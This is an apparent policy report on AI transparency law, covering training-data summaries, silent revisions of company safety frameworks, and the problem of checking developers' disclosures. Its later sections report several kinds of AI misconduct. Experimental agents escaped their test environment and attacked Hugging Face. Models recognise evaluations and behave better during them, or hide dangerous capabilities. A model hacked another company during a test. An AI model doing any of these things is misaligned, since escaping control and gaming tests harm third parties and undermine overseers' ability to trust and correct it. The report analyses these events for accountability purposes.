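She might then ask the model to recite a chapter. If it can't, she has learned little, since models are trained on a lot of text that nobody can get them to repeat. If it can, she has stronger evidence that the chapter was in the training data, but not proof. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data, apparently by piecing together fragments.

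She needs membership access, meaning a truthful yes or no from someone who can search the data. Neither law gives her a right to that. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary and covers websites rather than books. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to answer them, for at least $1,000 per violation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025), an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers in December 2025 not to require such answers and to focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes.

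Membership access would also have problems. A search for exact wording would miss a translation or a badly scanned copy, while a search for short phrases might find only a review that quoted the book. Someone would also need access to the data to check that the company had searched honestly. Even confirming that her book was used would not necessarily win her any money, because US courts may decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use. At present she may have to sue to find out whether it was used. In one lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data.

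### Personal data

Summaries are more useful for some privacy questions. A ChatGPT user can learn from the GPT-6 Astra summary whether OpenAI trains on people's conversations, and can then opt out. But the answer is easy to misread. OpenAI answers no to the question about interactions with "the AI model", presumably because nobody outside the company had used Astra yet. It answers yes to the next question, about its other products, and names ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

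A person also needs membership access to find out whether a model's training data contains their name and address. OpenAI's California summary says only that some of its data "may include personal information". Requests under privacy law have not worked well so far as an alternative. Researchers at two Californian universities sent formal requests for their data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

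A public search tool would create a privacy risk here that it would not create for books. If anyone could type in a name and a diagnosis and learn whether the pair appeared in the training data, the tool would leak private information. The company would have to verify who was asking.

### Leaked test questions

Test questions that leak into the training data can inflate a model's score. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions leaked. The model gets all 200 right from memory and 60% of the other 800, which is 480. Its published score is 68%, although it gets only 60% of unfamiliar questions right. A rival that scored 65% without having seen any of the questions would look worse despite being better.

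A developer can state in its description that it removed known test questions before training. An outsider needs membership access to check whether a specific question remained in the training data. Neither law specifically requires developers to disclose leaked questions, and AB 2013 may obscure the issue because it defines training to include testing. A developer could list a dataset without saying whether it used the data to teach the model or only to test it.

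This problem is easier to solve than the novelist's. The developer can search its own data for each test's questions and publish the share of them it finds, which reveals hardly anything about the rest of the data. Readers would still have to trust the search, and reworded questions are hard to detect.

### What companies published in California

OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 has fewer than 300 words. Besides the statements on copyright and personal information, it mentions public data, data from partners and users, synthetic data, and "trillions of tokens" of content, but it names no dataset. It says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that starts in about March 2013, before the company existed. Neither document explains the difference.

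Google also published a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledges that datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. According to Shen and colleagues, Anthropic tries to address every item in the law and gives some information about how it acquired and processed its data. They judge that none of the three summaries is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

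These three companies' early examples may influence what others publish. Goodwin reports that many developers were apparently waiting to see the leading companies' summaries, and expects those developers to base their own on them.

### Grading the EU summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the EU summaries. They broke the template into 242 checks, with separate checks, for example, for the provider's name and its contact details. A summary earned a full mark, half a mark or nothing on each check that applied, and more important checks had greater weight. The researchers combined the marks into two percentages, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). One researcher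 scored each summary and another verified the scores.

A search in January 2026 began with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them. It found four from smaller providers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as the official summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
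| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish-language project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Five documents are too few to say much about the industry, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. They graded the text of each document without seeing the training data, so well-written false statements could have scored highly. Bria AI had an easier task than most because it reported training only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

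The large developers published summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained the power to issue fines and months after the model's release. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website from the same research team, listed 80 summaries and had graded 64. All six graded summaries from OpenAI got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's two got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, and Anthropic's got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The top grades still went to small providers with open models, including the French company Pleias.

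The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Four are from IBM and two are from Writer, companies that both scored in the top three in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist, because companies often put them in obscure places. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

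AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes faults in the summaries available in early August. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, though the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl without giving the edition. Some used noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. The GPT-6 Astra summary, published a month later, has similar faults. Asked for the latest date of data collection, OpenAI answers that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August 2026, which sets no limit for the rest. Asked whether it has licensed content from rights holders, it ticks "Other", a box that is not in the template, instead of yes or no.

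### Why a candid summary is risky

Companies have a good reason to be vague about their training data. If a developer names a dataset of pirated books, every author whose work is in it has evidence for a copyright claim. Withholding the name risks a penalty under the disclosure law, but that penalty may be much smaller than the copyright damages.

In California, the penalty for omitting a dataset is far smaller than the potential cost of naming it. Because AB 2013 names no enforcer, Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If naming one dataset raised the chance of a settlement like Anthropic's $1.5 billion one by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $15 million, or 6,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. Private plaintiffs add little pressure. They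 would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not merely because the developer trained on their work, and even then they could not collect civil penalties.

Publishing nothing is much riskier in Europe, where fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But a company can still gain by publishing a vague summary if the AI Office accepts it. Before enforcement began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the large developers were each waiting for someone else to publish the first fully compliant summary. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces companies to give away trade secrets.

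The risk of lawsuits also makes summaries harder to interpret. A developer that used pirated books has a strong reason to write in generalities, while one that licensed all its data can say so with little risk. A developer with mostly respectable data may also be vague, because it can't be sure what a crawl of billions of pages contains, so readers can't conclude from vagueness alone that a developer is hiding bad data.

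### The case for summaries

Summaries take little work to produce. The EU form is six pages when blank, and OpenAI's completed version for GPT-6 Astra is seven. Small projects filled it in well before any of the leading companies did. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), a Tech Policy Press article by the researchers behind the grades, argues that well-funded laboratories should certainly be able to do the same. Membership access would take far more work, since a company would have to build a search system, keep it accurate and defend its answers in disputes.

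Summaries also settle some questions without further access. A website owner who learns the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, can instruct it to stay away in future. A business that wants an image generator trained only on licensed pictures can identify one from Bria's summary, if it trusts Bria's account. The GPT-6 Astra summary shows that OpenAI generated some of the training data with three of its own earlier models. A developer that must say how it obtained its data also has some reason to avoid methods it would be embarrassed to report, but only if the law requires it to be specific.

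A good summary would give the novelist a starting point. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about an illustrator, who may get a dataset's source and collection period to check, but no searchable list of works. Journalists and researchers can follow such leads on behalf of many people at once. A written statement also gives former employees and data suppliers a specific claim to contradict if they know it is false, which matters because outsiders can verify so little themselves.

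The EU has begun to act on the summaries. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026 and has opened a complaint tool. The office will not check whether a company used a particular book, but it can demand corrections to an incomplete summary. Anyone who compares OpenAI's summary with the template can see that the domain names are missing. If the AI Office made OpenAI supply them, the novelist would at least know which websites to search for copies of her book.

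## Safety frameworks and incident reports: the first year under legal duties

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, justify material changes to them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies have since revised their frameworks extensively, and readers often can't tell from a company's own explanation which promises it changed. If a company departs from its framework, critics can now accuse it of violating the law as well as breaking a promise. The public knows much less about safety incidents, because companies report them to the state in confidence.

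### Measuring silent changes

A company can still rewrite its framework, so anyone relying on it has to notice each change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many changes a reader could identify from the companies' own explanations.

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with their changelogs and announcements. Seven had issued at least two versions, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The pairs contained 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version.

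A commitment is any statement that the company will, or may, do something. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Renumbering a section would not count. Microsoft made a material change, for example, when it replaced a promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months with a promise to do so at least every twelve months.

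Zhu then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change was "announced" if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it had changed. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but not that the discussions would become less frequent. A change was "silent" if the account did not identify it at all.

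If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, then:

strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the beta version of its Preparedness Framework and version 2. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. OpenAI did not fully announce 57% of the changes (24 of 42, the strict rate) and did not mention 24% at all (10 of 42, the lenient rate).

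One of the changes OpenAI announced allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI did not announce a change to outside scrutiny, which is missing from the 12 items in its changelog. The beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", while version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

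| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New version published before 2026** | | | | | | |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| **New version published in 2026** | | | | | | |
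| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of what it had changed, so they have no rate.

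Longer explanations were not reliably better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and a strict rate of 48%. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

### How far to trust the figures

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. A changelog normally groups related edits, so splitting one commitment into three can turn one omission into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The rates also give every change equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as holding fewer review meetings.

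Claude Fable 5.1 did the first round of coding under Zhu's instructions. Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases, and nobody else has checked the coding by hand. Claude models also did all the further coding used to test the results, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

Two of these models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate in the sample still differed by only a few points between coders.

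The lenient rate is less certain. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The same review lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

Zhu also had no comparison group. Banks or airlines might explain changes to their policies just as poorly, or much better.

### Weaker promises, vaguer announcements

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as material changes, as they do in the silent revision rates, the share falls to about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

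Companies were less clear about weakening their safety frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they did not mention 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions for which companies gave an account of the changes, although some of those contained very few strengthenings, and OpenAI's had only two.

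The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Removing the number makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

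Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be most eager to describe the new features they worked on. Some companies also announced unwelcome changes plainly. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### Before and after SB 53

The strict rate rose from 60% in the three earlier revisions to 67% in the five later ones. It should have fallen in 2026 if the legal duty to justify changes had made companies more forthcoming. But the mix of companies differs between the two groups, and of the two companies that appear in both, Google DeepMind's rate fell from 75% to 48% while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. The figures therefore can't show what effect the law had, but they give no sign that it solved the problem.

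The frameworks also gained more new commitments in 2026. By Zhu's counts, additions made up 46% of material changes in the five later revisions and 26% in the three earlier ones. Just over half of the later additions came from Meta. Companies may have made some of the later additions to cover the ten subjects SB 53 requires, but Zhu's counts don't show how many.

A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a voluntary commitment. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. Microsoft replaced its own stricter review schedule with a twelve-month one and cited regulation as the reason.

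xAI's latest revision is the hardest to square with the new duty. The company made 44 material changes in June 2026, when the duty had been in force for months. Among other things, xAI dropped a numerical test for releasing a model, which was that the model should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. It substituted a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu found no account of the revision. That does not prove a violation, because SB 53 leaves "material" undefined and applies the word to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu applied it to each commitment.

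### Anthropic's version 3

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the industry's best-known promises, to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in 2026, makes any delay depend on the competition. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

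Anthropic announced this change clearly and explained it at length. It wrote that it wanted its unilateral commitments to be "difficult but still achievable", and that the whole industry would have to address some risks together.

Other changes in the same revision were easier to miss. Of 86 material changes, 58 counted as silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not the removal of the fourfold trigger, so Zhu counted the change as partially announced.

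Anthropic also silently dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It moved its commitments on security audits into a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but its account of version 3.0 does not connect the two. A reader who saw only the new policy might think Anthropic had abandoned the audits. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions, but readers can't check it against the first three because Anthropic has withdrawn them from its website.

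Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu tested the value of a redline on the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written descriptions missed two of them on the strict measure.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction so that readers can check the list against the text. Microsoft's entry might read: "Discussion of improvements: every six months before, at least every twelve months now. Weaker." This is about as long as Microsoft's actual entry and much more informative.

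California and the EU both require less specific disclosures. SB 53 requires companies to explain why a framework changed, but not to identify every change. The EU's Code requires signatories to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A company could probably satisfy the changelog requirement with a line such as "we refined our evaluation procedures".

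Requiring companies to report their changes is useful even though anyone can compare two documents with software, because a reader may not have both versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its web address or version label, and two of the new files contained material changes. Software also can't show which edits the company considers important.

A list of framework changes would be least reliable where a change is open to interpretation, because companies would decide for themselves which changes were material and whether each weakened the framework. They could hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, or call a weakening a clarification. Still, a wrong entry would be a specific public statement that others could challenge. The list would also help outside auditors, who would not notice that a company used to promise more if they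 compared its conduct only with its current framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

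The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Before 2026, such a release would have been a broken promise at most, but now it could violate SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had stated this interpretation in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI believed that the model lacked such autonomy and therefore had not needed the safeguards, and the company was "confident" that it had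 complied with SB 53.

The disagreement was partly about what the wording required and partly about what the model could do. If high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI's own classification shows that the model needed them. If long-range autonomy is also necessary, someone has to measure it. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out this capability, since the company's previous model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

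Some outsiders also rejected OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

Every written policy needs some interpretation, and OpenAI did publish its own when it released the model. But it did so in a system card, so someone comparing successive versions of the Preparedness Framework would not have found it. If companies can resolve ambiguities in their own favour when they release a model, they have less reason to write clear policies.

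Publication let The Midas Project compare the framework with the system card and make a specific allegation within days, but the group had no power to settle the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The public therefore did not learn whether the state accepted OpenAI's interpretation or had even considered it.

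### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The allegations are in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has yet ruled on them.

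The number of incidents is the part of the case most relevant to disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the description of the complaint in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them.

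The numbers do not measure how serious the other incidents were. An agent that briefly reached a website it should not have could count the same as one that broke into another company's servers. The state complains that it cannot judge the seriousness either, because OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".

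The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies the monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework as one of those policies. The second is public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

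The Unfair Competition Law is useful to the state because it covers "unlawful" practices, so breaches of other statutes can support a claim, and because it is not limited to catastrophic risk. But its penalties are low, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A court could reach a much larger total, for instance by counting the customers who relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders requiring the company to change how it tests models. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders could matter far more than the penalties.

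OpenAI had published its own report on the July attack in August, acknowledging that models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General.

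In August, SHOOTonline carried a report that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test and that Anthropic had described incidents of its own. The report supports OpenAI's point that other companies have the same problem, but it doesn't refute the allegation that OpenAI told the public about only some of its incidents and withheld details from investigators.

### What the public knows about incident reports

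Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so people outside the companies and the government can't use them to find out what happened in July. They also can't know whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, how many reports other developers have filed, or what the state did with those reports, unless OpenAI or an official reveals it.

Even if OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, it may have had to report very few of those incidents to the state. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and news accounts of the July attack describe neither. The attack could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but it is unclear whether this applies,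 since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive it.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents, so it may look safer than a more careful rival.

People have mostly learned about these events in other ways. Some developers described their own incidents publicly. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed one in September (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). The Attorney General then cited the figure of more than 80 in a public court document. If the case goes forward, evidence in court could reveal more about OpenAI's incidents than the reporting system is designed to publish.

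The first official summary of incident reports is due in 2027 and will be anonymous. If it records 12 incidents, readers won't know whether they came from one company or several. They also won't know whether the total is low because the models behaved well, because the definition is narrow, or because developers missed or concealed other incidents. The state could make the total more useful by also publishing how many developers filed a report and how many incidents it learned about from sources other than the developers, if it could do so without identifying the companies.

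### Official action so far

The lawsuit grew out of a formal investigation that Bonta announced in September 2026. The California Department of Justice is also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work. Such staff could help with questions like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, where a lawyer can interpret the framework but the state also has to judge how autonomous the model is.

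The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. These requests are not findings that a company has broken the law. The office can notice a weakened promise more easily than the public can, because signatories to the Code must send it every update to their frameworks. Zhu points out that the office already has the documents needed to calculate a silent revision rate for each signatory.

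## How outsiders can check whether a disclosure is true

Developers write most AI disclosures themselves and run most of the tests behind them. An outsider with the released model can repeat some of those tests. Outsiders can find out how a company trains, secures or uses its models only if the company gives them access or a government compels it to. Forecasts of future risk are hard for anyone to check.

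### What each kind of claim needs

| Subject of the claim | Example | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's performance | The model answers 80% of a public test correctly | The model, the questions and the test settings |
| The company's conduct | Staff review every change to the training code | Internal records, systems and staff |
| Future risk | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | No decisive check exists, but experts can examine the reasoning |

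Outsiders can't always check even test scores. Developers run some tests for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did when it simulated a propaganda campaign, and the public can't use that version. A developer can also update a model that runs on its own servers, so an outsider who repeats a test may be using a different version. People who download an open-weight model avoid this problem because their copy stays the same.

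Claims about a company's conduct include where it got its training data and how well it protects its model weights. The novelist looking for her book could not establish where the training data came from. Claims about internal use are especially hard to check because outsiders may not know that a model exists.

Forecasts of catastrophic risk are hard to check because catastrophes are rare. If the true risk were 1% a year, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, about 99% of the time. Ten years without one would therefore give little evidence about which estimate was right. Shorter-term forecasts are more useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking a developer's technical staff whether its alignment methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. Someone could later compare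 their answers with what happened.

### How an accurate score can mislead

A developer can report a score honestly and still mislead readers, for instance if the model memorised leaked test questions during training. It can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs a test five times and the scores vary around 70%, with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of the five scores will be about 72.3% and the worst about 67.7%. If the test measures coding skill, the developer gains by publishing the best score, which helps advertise the model. If it measures whether the model could help someone build a weapon, a high score may trigger expensive precautions, so the developer gains by publishing the worst. Both are real results, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing how many runs there were.

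A reported test result can depend heavily on the test method. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A developer could accurately report either number. The result also depends on which tools the model had, how long it worked and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability.

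STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities and how well people did on the same tasks. Without these details, an expert can't tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or a weak test. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index showed that developers often leave them out.

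A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 2%, and the developer could publish that figure in good faith.

Recent evidence suggests that AI models can recognise tests and behave differently during them, though the extent of the problem is uncertain. In research that Charnock and colleagues cite, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2% early in one phase of training to more than 20% later. Mentioning a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour because of it, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Other researchers have shown experimentally that models can hide dangerous capabilities during evaluations.

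Tests can fail for other reasons too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model it called "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Warning signs can also appear midway through training and no longer be visible by the end, so an assessor who receives only the finished model may miss them.

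### Would a company lie in writing?

Outsiders would need fewer checks if companies had little reason to lie. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026) that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports on internal use. Charnock is also the lead author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

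The April paper concerns models that developers use for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining the systems that train other models. It proposes disclosures in four categories:

- capabilities, including how far internal models surpass public ones
- usage, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
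- safety measures, including whether the company has tried to fool its own monitors
- governance, including which uses the company prohibits and who has access

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted assessors would get the sensitive details.

In their April paper, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, and that a developer could understate its risks. They reply that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks from internal use. A company's statements form a written record that regulators and others can use against it if a safety claim later proves false or incomplete.

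Events in 2026 give this argument some support. The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI's published documents. In its lawsuit, California could compare the number of incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly with the larger number the company allegedly admitted to investigators.

But in the lawsuit, the larger number came from an investigation. A written record makes a false statement easier to prove once someone has found the truth, but it does much less to help them find it. SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. Damage to a company's reputation is a greater threat, but it depends on the truth coming out.

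The argument also applies less well to the facts about internal use than to the framework. A framework is public, but it mostly describes what a company intends to do. Under SB 53, companies send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of what their internal models might do. Former employees, journalists and competitors never see these summaries, so they can't contradict them.

A written record also deters specific lies more than it deters vagueness. "We monitor our internal agents" is true whether the monitoring covers 99% of their activity or 40%, so a company worried about its record can choose the vague sentence, as several did in their training data summaries. The April paper notes that pressure to disclose may also lead developers to avoid examining their own practices closely, in case they find something unflattering.

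Finally, an honest disclosure can still be wrong because the company doesn't know about a problem. When an outside assessor examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents in March 2026, he found weaknesses that the company had not known about, so an honest report written the month before would have left them out. The written record is therefore most useful for specific public claims that someone with inside access will later examine, and is a weak safeguard for confidential reports that nobody inspects.

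### Five ways to check

| Method | Access needed | Who pays | Who controls publication | How independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The model, preferably before release and without safeguards | The developer or the tester's funders | Depends on the contract | The tester fears losing access |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents | The developer or the assessor's funders | Depends on the contract | The assessor fears losing access, or hopes for a job at the company |
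| Audit against a standard | Records and evidence that controls work | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, unless a law requires publication | The auditor wants repeat business, or helped design the controls |
| Official demand for records | Whatever the law lets officials request | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The government, within secrecy rules | Officials face political pressure or rely on the company's expertise |
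| Whistleblowing | What the employee already knows | The employee bears most of the risk | The employee and whoever receives the report | The employee has a grievance or sees only part of the picture |

### Testing from outside

Outside testers usually query a version of the model over the internet before its release. This can produce an independent score, but it reveals little about whether the developer's monitoring or security works. Developers also largely decide when to invite testers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate" in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

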